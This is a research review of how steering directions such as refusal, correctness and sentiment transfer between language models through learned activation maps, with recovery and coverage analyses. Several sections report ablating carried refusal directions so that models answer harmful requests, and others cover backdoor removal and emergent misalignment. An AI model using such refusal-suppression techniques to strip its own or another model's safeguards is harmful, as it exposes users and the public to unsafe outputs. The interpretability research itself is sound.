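Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on ten million tokens of text, pairing the two models' activations at every token. This requires a shared tokenizer, because both models must divide the text in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues paired activations only at the last token of each prompt, so they could fit maps between model families with different tokenizers.

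### Choices that can change the result

**Layers.** The most common rule is to match layers at the same relative depth. For layer l_T of a target with L_T layers, the matching layer of a source with L_S layers is about (L_S/L_T) · l_T, so layer 10 of 40 corresponds to layer 8 of 32. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) follows this rule closely, matching layer 20 of 26 in the smaller Gemma 2 model with layer 33 of 42 in the larger one. Bello and colleagues recommend similar relative depths, but list maps from layer 20 to layer 20, which are 77% and 48% of the way through their models. Both papers report that steering vectors transferred, so the rule isn't always necessary.

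Sudakov and colleagues use a method that learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer, with weights that can vary from prompt to prompt. Across 42 pairs of models, the weights roughly matched layers by depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Limiting each target layer to one or a few source layers made the reconstructed activations less accurate.

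Even a perfect map can't help if the intervention has no effect at the chosen layer. Armstrong and colleagues normally worked halfway through each network. In one target model, the native refusal direction had no effect there at any strength they tried, but three-quarters of the way through, it could make the model decline every harmless prompt. If they had stayed at the midpoint, they would have had no native effect for comparison.

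A mapped vector is often too short because the ridge penalty shrinks it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore set its length in proportion to the typical norm of the target's residual stream. They give the native and control directions the same length, so the comparison tests only direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues also restore the activations' original norm after steering, so the intervention changes only the activations' direction. For example, activations of (3, 4) have a norm of 5. Dividing by the norm gives (0.6, 0.8), adding half of the unit vector (1, 0) gives (1.1, 0.8), and rescaling to a norm of 5 gives about (4.04, 2.94).

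The strength of the push can still affect the result of a comparison. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared a direction's effect on a model in ordinary chat with its effect on the same model using tools. In all five cases where this was possible, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. This can happen when the effect follows an S-shaped curve and one setting needs a stronger push than the other. The ratio is then low where only one curve has begun to rise and close to 1 where both have levelled off. Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve and comparing the strengths that produce half of the full effect. The same reasoning applies when comparing a carried direction with a native one.

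**Token position.** Armstrong and colleagues fit the map at the last token of each prompt but add the direction at every position. Balasubramanian and colleagues intervene only at the final token, and Oozeer and colleagues only at the trigger. In Oozeer and colleagues' Llama models, replacing the trigger's activations worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the models had moved the information to later tokens by then. A transfer may therefore fail because the experimenters intervened at the wrong token.

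**Labelled target data.** Researchers often call a transfer label-free when they fit the map and carry the direction without labels from the target, but they may still use those labels to choose settings such as the layer or the strength of the intervention. Armstrong and colleagues use the native direction to set the strength and, for one model, the layer. They use the same settings for the control directions, so the comparison is fair, but someone without labels would need another way to choose them. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose the strength and the rank k by trying many values on a separate set of problems. Kim and Han choose each model's layer by how well its directions agree with those of other models, which requires finding the target's native directions first. This probably made little difference to their detection results, since using the same relative depth for every model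 worked about as well.

### The recovery ratio

To judge a carried direction, Armstrong and colleagues compute its recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E is the measured behaviour, such as the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, and E₀ is its value without intervention. At one intervention strength, their target models declined an average of 2% of harmless prompts without intervention, 66% with the native direction, and 45% with directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. These averages give a recovery of (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or about 67%.

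Subtracting the baseline is essential when the untouched model already shows much of the behaviour. Kim and Han steered a Mistral model towards positive sentiment and scored its text from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.662, and the native direction raised this to 0.894. Percentages calculated from their results differ greatly depending on whether the baseline is subtracted.

| | Carried direction | Random direction |
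|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Score divided by the native score | 81% | 76% |
| Recovery | 27% | 8% |
| Change from negative to positive steering, divided by the native change | 46% | 15% |

The simple ratio of scores makes even a random direction look successful. The last row is based on the kind of change that Kim and Han report. Its value is higher than recovery because the carried direction was better at making the text negative than at making it positive.

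Recovery can exceed 100%, because the native direction is only an estimate from a limited set of prompts and a carried one may work better. Recovery is also unstable when the native direction has little effect. If the native direction changes 2% of answers and the carried one changes 3%, recovery is 150%, although the difference could easily be noise. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues count a model as a target for refusal only if its native direction raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. Their averages therefore exclude models in which the native direction barely works.

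Other measures of success count the prompts on which steering works. A win rate is the share of prompts on which steering moves the answer in the intended direction. If the native direction raises every answer's score by ten points and the carried one by only one point, both have a win rate of 100%, but recovery is 10%. Oozeer and colleagues' "transfer rate" is the share of prompts steerable with the native intervention on which the carried one also succeeds. It excludes prompts on which only the carried intervention works, so it can't exceed 100%.

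Researchers can test a map by applying it to the source's activations for a prompt and checking whether the closest real activations in the target come from the same prompt. On one such retrieval score, Sudakov and colleagues' method reached 0.83 for models of similar size, compared with 0.73 for matching by relative depth. But retrieval scores don't measure behaviour. A map can score well by preserving topic and wording while losing a direction that accounts for very little of the variation between prompts, even if the target's refusals depend on that direction. For this reason, Sudakov and colleagues also tested their maps by carrying probes and steering vectors.

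## Do steering directions work in models they were not found in?

Most researchers who carry steering directions between language models start with refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that influences refusal in each of the 13 chat models they examined, so the target model usually has its own direction to compare with the transferred one. Refusal can also be tested both by adding the direction, which should make a model decline a harmless question about yoga, and by removing it, which should make the model answer requests it would normally decline.

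### Scoring refusal

Refusals are easy to score because chat models phrase them in similar ways. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) used two common methods in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. One searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The other uses Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to check whether the answer is free of harmful content.

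Counting refusal phrases and classifying answers with Llama Guard can give different results. In one model, a prompt-based technique reduced the share of harmful requests that received a refusal phrase from 97% to 0%, and steering with the model's own refusal direction also reduced it to 0%. The two techniques look equally effective by this count, but Llama Guard classified 57% of the answers as safe with the prompt-based technique and only 16% with steering.

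Suppressed refusals are harder to interpret than induced ones. If a model produces gibberish, its output no longer contains "I'm sorry", so a count of refusal phrases would score it as a successful suppression. Gibberish can't be mistaken for an induced refusal, such as a polite refusal to discuss yoga.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that refusal may also depend on more than one direction. Suppose a model represents requests about fraud as (1, 0) and requests about violence as (0, 1), and refuses both. If three-quarters of the harmful prompts concern fraud, the rest concern violence, and harmless prompts average (0, 0), then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives the direction (0.75, 0.25). Ablating this direction reduces the fraud coordinate from 1 to 0.1, but the violence coordinate only from 1 to 0.9. The direction would then work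 for fraud but mostly fail for violence, both in the source model and in any target model to which it was mapped perfectly.

### Backdoors and shared concepts

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) tested two safety tasks in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families: removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) and refusing harmful prompts. They report that steering vectors carried from one model to another changed the second model's outputs predictably on both tasks.

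A backdoor makes a clean test because the experimenters know exactly what triggers it. But Oozeer and colleagues trained the same backdoor into their models, which may have made the relevant activations easier to match. The refusal results are better evidence about behaviour that models acquired separately. In a third task, the researchers tied useful knowledge to a backdoor and tested whether models could keep one without the other. They also used autoencoders to switch between the behaviour of a base model and its fine-tuned version, but the two start from the same weights.

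Oozeer and colleagues had mixed results with affine maps, as the previous section described. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that linear maps were enough to carry steering vectors between models. They also found that one map worked across different concepts.

This second finding matters because a map could succeed on one concept without capturing anything else. For example, a map that turns (x, y) into (0, x) carries the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the transfer works if (0, 1) is the correct counterpart. But the same map turns the direction (0, 1) into (0, 0), erasing a second concept that lies along it. A map that carries several concepts must preserve more of the relationship between the two spaces.

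Both papers also report that directions from smaller models can steer larger ones. This would let researchers find a direction in a small model, which takes less compute, and then use it in a large one.

The size of such effects is hard to compare across studies. Pinto notes that Agarwal (2026) summarises steering results as a win rate at a chosen strength. This does not show how large each change was or what would happen at other strengths.

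### Transfer within and between families

Sudakov and colleagues carried refusal directions between seven chat models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 42 ordered pairs. They fitted their maps on about 1,000 general instructions and used no refusal data. Their method, MATCHA, uses one map in each direction. Let A turn the target's activations x into the source's, and let B turn the source's activations into the target's. If v is the source's refusal intervention, the change to the target is

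Δ = B(A(x) + v) − B(A(x))

Subtracting the second term removes the error that the round trip would introduce even without steering. Because MATCHA's maps are nonlinear, the change can vary from prompt to prompt.

The experiments tested suppression. The table gives the share of 387 harmful requests to which the target gave an answer that a classifier judged unsafe. (The paper itself calls the steered model the "source".)

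| Direction from | Target | Pairs | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 6 | 69–90% | 81% |
| Llama | Qwen | 9 | 23–66% | 38% |
| Qwen | Llama | 9 | 8–91% | 48% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 6 | 2–65% | 26% |
| Gemma | Llama or Qwen | 6 | 30–87% | 55% |
| Llama or Qwen | Gemma | 6 | 4–26% | 13% |

Llama directions worked much better in other Llama models than in Qwen models. But Qwen directions had less effect on average in other Qwen models than in Llama models, so directions do not always transfer better within a family than between families.

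How well a direction transfers seems to depend at least as much on the individual source and target models as on whether they share a family. Directions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced unsafe answers to 80–91% of requests in the three Llama models, about as many as directions from within the Llama family. Directions from the two smaller Qwen models produced unsafe answers to 8–49%. In the largest Qwen model, Llama directions produced unsafe answers to 24–26% of requests, and directions from the smaller Qwen models to only 2–3%.

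These figures aren't recovery ratios, because the results for individual pairs don't include the native direction's effect in each target. A low figure could therefore mean that the map didn't preserve the direction or that the target is hard to steer with any direction. The comparison also doesn't include random directions.

Some of the successes also came from pushing towards refusal, the opposite of what was predicted to work. Sudakov and colleagues tried pushing both towards refusal and away from it, and kept whichever suppressed more refusals on a separate set of prompts. In six of the 42 pairs, that was the push towards refusal. All six used directions from the two smaller Qwen models and produced unsafe answers to 2–40% of requests. If pushing towards refusal reduces refusals, the carried direction doesn't have its expected role in the target model.

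MATCHA had a higher average than five other methods on all three sets of harmful requests. Those averages don't include a simpler method, an ordinary neural network that maps all layers at once without an explicit correspondence between them. On the set of 387 requests, the ordinary network averaged about 45% across model pairs and MATCHA about 43%. MATCHA was the best method in 10 pairs and the ordinary network in eight. When the researchers kept the source model's steering strength instead of choosing a new one for each pair, the ordinary network was best in 14 pairs and MATCHA in 10.

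The ordinary network did much worse than MATCHA at matching activations from the same prompt. The experiments therefore give clearer evidence that many-to-many layer maps help reconstruct activations than that they help carry refusal directions. MATCHA did slightly better than matching layers by relative depth at carrying a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions. The probe's average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative-depth matching.

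### A direction that changed nothing

Shnaidman and colleagues reported that steering directions completely failed to transfer. They studied masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Each position can use information from the whole text, while most chat models write one token at a time and can use only earlier tokens.

Refusal directions found in LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, worked across languages within that model. Ablating a direction found with English prompts reduced refusal phrases in answers to Chinese requests from 97% to 1%, and ablating one found with Chinese prompts reduced them in answers to English requests from 86% to 3%. But when the researchers applied the English direction to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary chat model, they measured no change in refusals or in Llama Guard's judgements. They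 concluded that the two kinds of model represent safety differently.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because it applied LLaDA's vector directly to Llama's activations, and the paper describes no map between the models. The coordinates of separately trained models have no shared meaning, so there was no reason to expect the copied vector to point along the corresponding direction in Llama.

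Ablating an arbitrary direction should have almost no effect. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so ablating a random direction removes on average 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, of a vector's squared length. Moving a direction between two ordinary chat models without a fitted map would probably give the same null result, even if both models declined requests by exactly the same steps. To test whether the architecture matters, researchers would need to fit a map between LLaDA and Llama, use it to carry the direction across, and compare the result with Llama's native direction.

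The weak results in Gemma are more informative because Sudakov and colleagues did fit maps. But these results don't show that Gemma declines requests in a different way, since Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal directions into a Gemma model in their study of 110 ordered pairs.

### Directions for reasoning

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether carried directions can improve a model's reasoning. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. They found each direction by comparing a source model's activations on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with its activations on prompts that asked only for the answer. They then carried the direction to a model of another size in the same family and asked that model only for the answer.

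The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is the improvement from steering as a share of the improvement from asking the target to reason step by step.

| Target | Direction from | No steering | Steered | Asked to reason | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% | 85% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 95% |
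| OLMo-2 7B | 1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% | 122% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 90% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues observed that directions usually helped more when carried from a small model to a large one. They suggest that large models contain most of the mechanisms of small ones, but not the other way round. The Gemma results are weak evidence for this because the smaller model also gained little from being asked to reason, so it may be bad at these problems. The OLMo results are a fairer comparison because the target is the same in both rows. There, the direction from the smaller model was much better on GSM8K, but only about one percentage point better on each of two other mathematics tests.

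Another explanation for the improvements is that the targets stopped following the instruction to give only the answer. Steering made their answers longer, and base models often do better when they write out their working. The main experiments compare carried directions with prompts and further training. They do not test random directions, which could show whether any large enough change to the activations has this effect.

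A second set of experiments took the steering direction from the difference between a base model and its chat version, with both asked to reason step by step. Carrying this direction from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter base model raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points on four mathematics tests. On one of them, the steered model scored 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the 14-billion-parameter chat model. That chat model is a weak comparison, because it scored below the smaller chat model on all four tests and below its own base model on one.

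Carrying a direction the other way, from the 14-billion-parameter model to the smaller one, gave mixed results. The average rose by 4.3 points when the researchers used examples from the same test to find the direction and fit the map, but fell by about 0.5 points when they used a larger set of problems from a different source.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering brings out abilities the target model already has. On this view, the carried direction works like a prompt. Its success is evidence that the two models share a way of switching on step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning that follows could still differ between them.

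### Image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, carried safety directions from language models into image generators. To find a direction, they averaged the differences in a language model's activations over 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely and one unsafely. They fitted maps between the models on about 27,000 harmless texts, mostly from Wikipedia and image captions. They then used the carried direction to steer the generator's text encoder, which reads the prompt.

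The experiment tested four image generators on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and used two automatic detectors to count unsafe results. The table shows the effect of a direction carried over from Llama-3.1-8B by ridge regression.

| Generator | No steering | Native direction | Carried direction | Random direction | Recovery, carried | Recovery, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
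| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 28.1% | 89% | 12% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 29.9% | 85% | −7% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 22.2% | 96% | 73% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 93% | 62% |

The carried direction had nearly as much effect as the native one in every generator. In the two Flux models, the random direction did almost nothing, so the effect was specific to the carried direction. In the other two, the random direction had well over half of the native effect, so recovery alone would greatly overstate the evidence for a shared direction.

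Image quality helps distinguish these cases. Poppi and colleagues measured how well images of harmless scenes matched their captions. In Qwen-Image, this score was 0.332 without steering, 0.319 with the carried direction and 0.279 with the random one. The random direction seems to have reduced unsafe content partly by making the generator follow its prompts less closely, while the carried direction reduced it with a much smaller drop in the score. In Z-Image-Turbo, the score fell from 0.319 to 0.287 with the carried direction and 0.274 with the random one, so the distinction is less clear.

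The choice of map also affected the balance between safety and quality. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, unsafe images from Z-Image-Turbo fell to 0.2%, compared with 9.1% for the native direction. But its FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from a set of reference images, more than doubled. In Flux1-Schnell, the same kind of map reduced unsafe images to 3.8% and gave a slightly better FID than the native direction.

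In these image generators, the researchers steered text encoders that are language models. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo use models from the Qwen family as their text encoders. The Flux models have two text encoders, and the researchers steered only one, an older language model called T5. The results are therefore evidence that different models represent unsafe descriptions similarly, and that generators use these representations. They don't test whether the parts that draw the image share anything with a language model.

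Poppi and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each category of unsafe content. In Flux1-Schnell, applying the directions for each prompt's known categories produced fewer unsafe images than applying a single overall direction, and the images matched their captions about as well. Applying an equal average of all the category directions gave intermediate results. A single direction can therefore transfer well but still miss differences between kinds of unsafe content that matter in the target model.

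## What decides how much of a direction's effect is carried over?

The studies in the previous section used different models, maps, prompts and measures, so it is hard to tell why some directions transferred better than others. Armstrong and colleagues kept most of these the same and varied the prompts used to fit the map. How well the refusal direction transferred depended far more on these prompts than on the models' families or sizes.

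### The 110-pair study

Armstrong and colleagues carried three tools between 11 chat models, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool was the refusal direction, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The team measured how often adding this direction made the target model refuse harmless prompts, and how much ablating it reduced refusals of harmful ones.

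The other two tools only read activations. The correctness direction points from wrong answers towards right ones, averaged over 50 questions with known answers. The researchers used it to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option whose activations lay furthest along the direction. They tested it on ARC, which has school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The third tool was a probe that separates positive film reviews from negative ones, built from 50 of each.

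They fitted their general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including mathematics, law and programming. For a second map, they added "task prompts", which resemble the prompts the tool works on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, the answer options for 200 questions from each test, or 256 film reviews. They fitted this map without using labels for the task prompts, and used none of these prompts to define or test the tools.

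Armstrong and colleagues compared each carried tool with three controls: a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the native one, and a random source direction sent through the general map. They ran the main experiments five times, each time with new prompts for the tools and maps and new control directions. For refusal, Mistral-7B served only as a source because it refuses only 9% of harmful prompts without intervention. That left 100 pairs for adding the refusal direction.

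The table shows average recovery for refusal and correctness, and accuracy for sentiment. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, and chance is 50%.

| Map fitted on | Refusal, adding | Refusal, ablating | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
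| Task prompts only | 101% | 79% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other collections | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, mapped | 0% | 2% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

On ARC and TruthfulQA, 0% recovery is the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A random direction does worse than that on ARC, which is why its recovery values are large and negative. The 16% recovery for the general map on ARC is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%. For refusal, the intervals are 37% to 70% with the general map and 99% to 106% with task prompts.

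These refusal figures were measured at one steering strength per target, the lowest tested at which the native direction made the model decline at least half of the harmless prompts. Across all tested strengths, recovery was 67% with the general map and 95% with task prompts. Task prompts helped less with ablation, whose effect also depends on layers other than the one where the researchers fitted the map.

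The ARC result shows that covering the right subject is not enough. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer. Adding the answer options for ten questions from each test raised recovery from 16% to 43%, and adding them for 200 raised it to 88%.

Refusal needed fewer additions. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery already averaged 102% and was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs. The lowest was 44%. Most of the weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target. Its native direction has one of the smallest effects, which makes recovery less stable.

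Model family and size made little difference to refusal once the map included task prompts. Recovery averaged 102% both within and between families. Directions from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and directions carried the other way recovered 96%. On ARC, however, larger source models worked better. The correctness and sentiment tools also transferred between chat models and base models. Recovery there averaged 93% to 101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% on ARC.

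### Carrying a tool or building a new one

Carrying a refusal direction over saves little work. A direction built in the target from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97% of the native effect, while the carried direction recovered 103% in the same runs.

For the other tools, carrying them over reduced the need for labelled examples in the target. Without labels, the only direction Armstrong and colleagues could build in the target was the main direction of variation among its activations. On ARC, that direction gave a recovery of −14%, while the carried direction reached 88%, about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions. A sentiment probe carried through a map fitted on data that included ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than a probe built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

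*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that a flexible map can produce the target's own refusal direction even if the models' representations are not shared, so it also tests a map restricted to rotations. This map is less flexible, but the problem remains because a rotation can turn any one direction into any other. The 54% recovery from ordinary questions is less affected by this problem, since the map was not fitted on a set of harmful and harmless instructions.

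### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score measures how much of a direction survives the ridge penalty.

Let δ be the source's direction, written as a row. The map turns it into δW, where W is the ridge solution (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀY_c. Suppose first that the two models correspond exactly, so that Y_c = X_cA for some matrix A. Substituting this into the formula gives

δW = δSA, where S = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀX_c

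The target's native direction would be δA, so S accounts for the whole difference. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains after applying S:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

S scales δ separately along each principal axis of the fitting data, which are the perpendicular axes along which the data vary independently. If s is the data's sum of squared deviations from the mean along one axis, S multiplies the part of δ along that axis by s/(s + λ). This is the usual shrinkage factor in ridge regression, which *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives. The factor is close to 1 if s is much larger than the penalty λ, one half if they are equal, and 0 if the data don't vary along the axis.

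For example, suppose the variation is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the penalty is 10, and the direction is (1, 1). The factors are 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so S turns (1, 1) into (0.91, 0.09). The length falls from 1.41 to 0.91, which gives a coverage of about 0.65. The direction also turns by 39 degrees, because its second component is now close to zero.

Now suppose extra prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 100 as well. S turns (1, 1) into (0.91, 0.91), and coverage rises to about 0.91. The result points in the same direction as (1, 1), and rescaling restores its length. Coverage is still below 1 because the score counts uniform shrinkage as a loss, even though it does no harm here.

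### The proposition

Real models don't correspond exactly, so Armstrong and colleagues make a weaker assumption. On both the map's prompts and the tool's prompts, the target's activations y depend on the source's activations x as

y = xA + b + ε

where b is a constant and ε is noise that averages zero and is independent of x. Under this assumption, they prove that the expected carried direction minus the expected native one is

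−λδ(X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹A

This follows because the expected directions are δSA and δA, and I − S equals λ(X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹. They also prove a limit on the angle θ between the two directions:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof bounds the length of the part of δ that S removes. Along each axis, S keeps a share s/(s + λ) of δ and removes λ/(s + λ). The squares of these two shares add up to at most 1, so the removed part is at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²) long. A stretches this part by at most a factor of ‖A‖, and dividing by the native direction's length gives the limit.

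In the example above, if A leaves every vector unchanged, κ is 1 and a coverage of 0.65 limits the angle to about 50 degrees. The actual angle is 39 degrees. The limit is much weaker when A shrinks the tool's direction more than others. If A preserves the length of some directions but shrinks this one to a tenth, κ is 10, and the formula limits the angle only if coverage exceeds about 0.995.

The theory predicts that recovery will rise as researchers add task prompts, because adding prompts at a fixed penalty can never raise a related limit on the error. Armstrong and colleagues chose a new penalty for every map, so this guarantee is only approximate in the experiments.

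### Does coverage track recovery?

Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for adding the refusal direction, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For sentiment, the correlation between coverage and accuracy relative to the native probe was 0.45.

For refusal, the relationship between coverage and recovery looks like a threshold. Runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered only 4%. Average coverage was 0.46 for the map fitted on mathematics problems, 0.88 for the general map and 0.995 for the map with task prompts.

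This threshold doesn't apply to the other tools. The general map had similar coverage for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64), but recovered 16% of the effect for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA. A researcher therefore can't predict from a score of 0.64 how well a new tool will transfer. The score is more useful for comparing possible sets of fitting prompts for the same tool.

A more direct measure is how well the map predicts the target's activations on the prompts that define the tool. It correlated with refusal recovery at 0.74, slightly higher than coverage did. But it requires running the target on those prompts, while coverage uses only the source's activations on them.

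### Maps that fail in another domain

Coverage may also explain an earlier finding by some of the same researchers. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps for 20 pairings of a larger and a smaller model. They fitted each map on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, then tested it on 100 questions from each set.

| Map fitted on | Average R² on TruthfulQA | Average R² on GSM8K |
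|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |

The maps failed on the other set in all 20 pairings. For one pairing, they also failed in all 16 combinations of layers tested. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces.

In the later study, Armstrong and colleagues found the same kind of failure across nine domains. Maps fitted on one domain averaged an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, almost as good as the specialised maps on their own domains. When the researchers left one domain out of the fitting data, R² on that domain was −0.62. The maps failed because they had to extrapolate, and including the missing domain solved the problem.

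R² can be very negative even when the two models' representations correspond perfectly. Suppose that one activation in the target always equals one in the source, but both are 0 throughout the data used to fit the map. The map then predicts 0 for every new prompt. If the activation has an average of 2 and a variance of 1 in another domain, the map's mean squared error there is 2² + 1 = 5. Always guessing that domain's average would give an error of 1, so R² is 1 − 5/1 = −4.

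One linear map can treat perpendicular subspaces differently, so the combined map could work for all nine domains even if each had its own subspace. Its success therefore doesn't show that the domains share a subspace, only that tools can transfer even if they don't, as long as the fitting data include the relevant domain.

The number of prompts also matters. A map fitted on only 600 questions, spread evenly over the nine domains, had an R² of 0.27 instead of 0.47. So a few examples from every domain may be enough to avoid the worst failures but not to produce an accurate map.

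### Differences between targets

With the general map, average refusal recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. Coverage can't explain this range, because the same source and prompts give similar coverage for every target. Coverage depends on the source's activations and the tool, and the target affects it only through the choice of penalty. Across the 100 refusal pairs with this map, the correlation between coverage and recovery was −0.05.

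The proposition allows such differences in κ, which depends on how the target represents the direction. Adding task prompts made κ matter less because the penalty had little left to remove. With these prompts, average recovery was at least 97% in every target.

When task prompts aren't available, a different measure can help researchers choose a source. Armstrong and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations on ordinary questions with activations mapped from the source, and measured how much this changed the target's next-token predictions. For a given target, sources that caused less change tended to give better refusal recovery, with a correlation of −0.46. Choosing the source that caused the least change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source for each target, which is known only afterwards, would have given 80%.

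A more accurate map can reduce a direction's effect, as happened with Phi-3-mini. Using task prompts lowered its recovery under ablation from 21–69%, depending on the source, to 4–13%. Armstrong and colleagues' maps work with activations scaled to length 1. Phi-3-mini's own refusal direction has little effect under ablation when it comes from scaled activations, and the more accurate map reproduced that weak direction more closely.

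### Nonlinear correspondence

The proposition also requires a linear relationship between the two models. If the relationship were strongly curved, a nonlinear map should carry refusal directions much better than a linear one, but the two worked equally well in the earlier comparison. Armstrong and colleagues also fitted a separate linear map around each test prompt, using only its closest neighbours in the fitting data. Maps based on 25 to 400 neighbours predicted the target's activations less accurately than a single map for all prompts, and larger neighbourhoods gave at most a small improvement.

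These local maps used ordinary questions, so they don't directly show whether the relationship is linear for harmful instructions or answer options. The general map, with an R² of 0.47, also leaves more than half of the variation in the target's activations unexplained. The proposition treats this remainder as noise, which is harmless if it is unrelated to the tool. But if the target represents some kinds of harmful request in a way that has no linear counterpart in the source, its native direction will include something that the carried direction lacks, however high the coverage.

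### Weak transfer in other studies

Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on general instructions without refusal data, and this low coverage may have contributed to the weak transfer they found from Llama to Qwen. But the same kind of data was enough for Llama directions to work well in other Llama models, so the target must matter too. Qwen2.5-7B was a difficult target in both studies when the map was fitted only on general prompts.

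In other cases, the native direction may have had little effect to carry over. In Agarwal's study of 20 ordered pairs, as Pinto summarises it, carried directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline. Because the native directions barely improved on the baseline, even a perfect map could not have carried over a large effect. Agarwal also reported that transfer gets worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. But small size alone doesn't prevent transfer, since the two smallest targets in the 110-pair study recovered 97% and 102% of refusal with task prompts.

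In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied directions associated with unsafe tool calls, such as those a recruitment system might make when asked to exclude applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They carried each direction from a smaller to a larger model of the same family, using maps fitted only on harmless requests that involved tools. Subtracting the carried direction reduced unsafe calls by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 points in Ministral-3-14B. Maps fitted on harmless prompts can therefore be enough to carry a safety direction, perhaps because these prompts had the same format as the harmful ones.

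Adding the direction had less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-70B, the carried direction increased unsafe calls by 28 points and the native one by 77. In Qwen3.5-27B, the carried direction increased them by 76 points and the native one by 1. The researchers chose the strength of each direction separately, which may account for part of these differences. But coverage can't explain why the carried direction had a much larger effect than the native one in Qwen3.5-27B, because the theory treats the native direction as the ideal result.

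*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reported the clearest failure of transfer between model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Directions carried between the models reduced this behaviour in 6 of 12 ordered pairs, but random or perpendicular directions often had similar effects.

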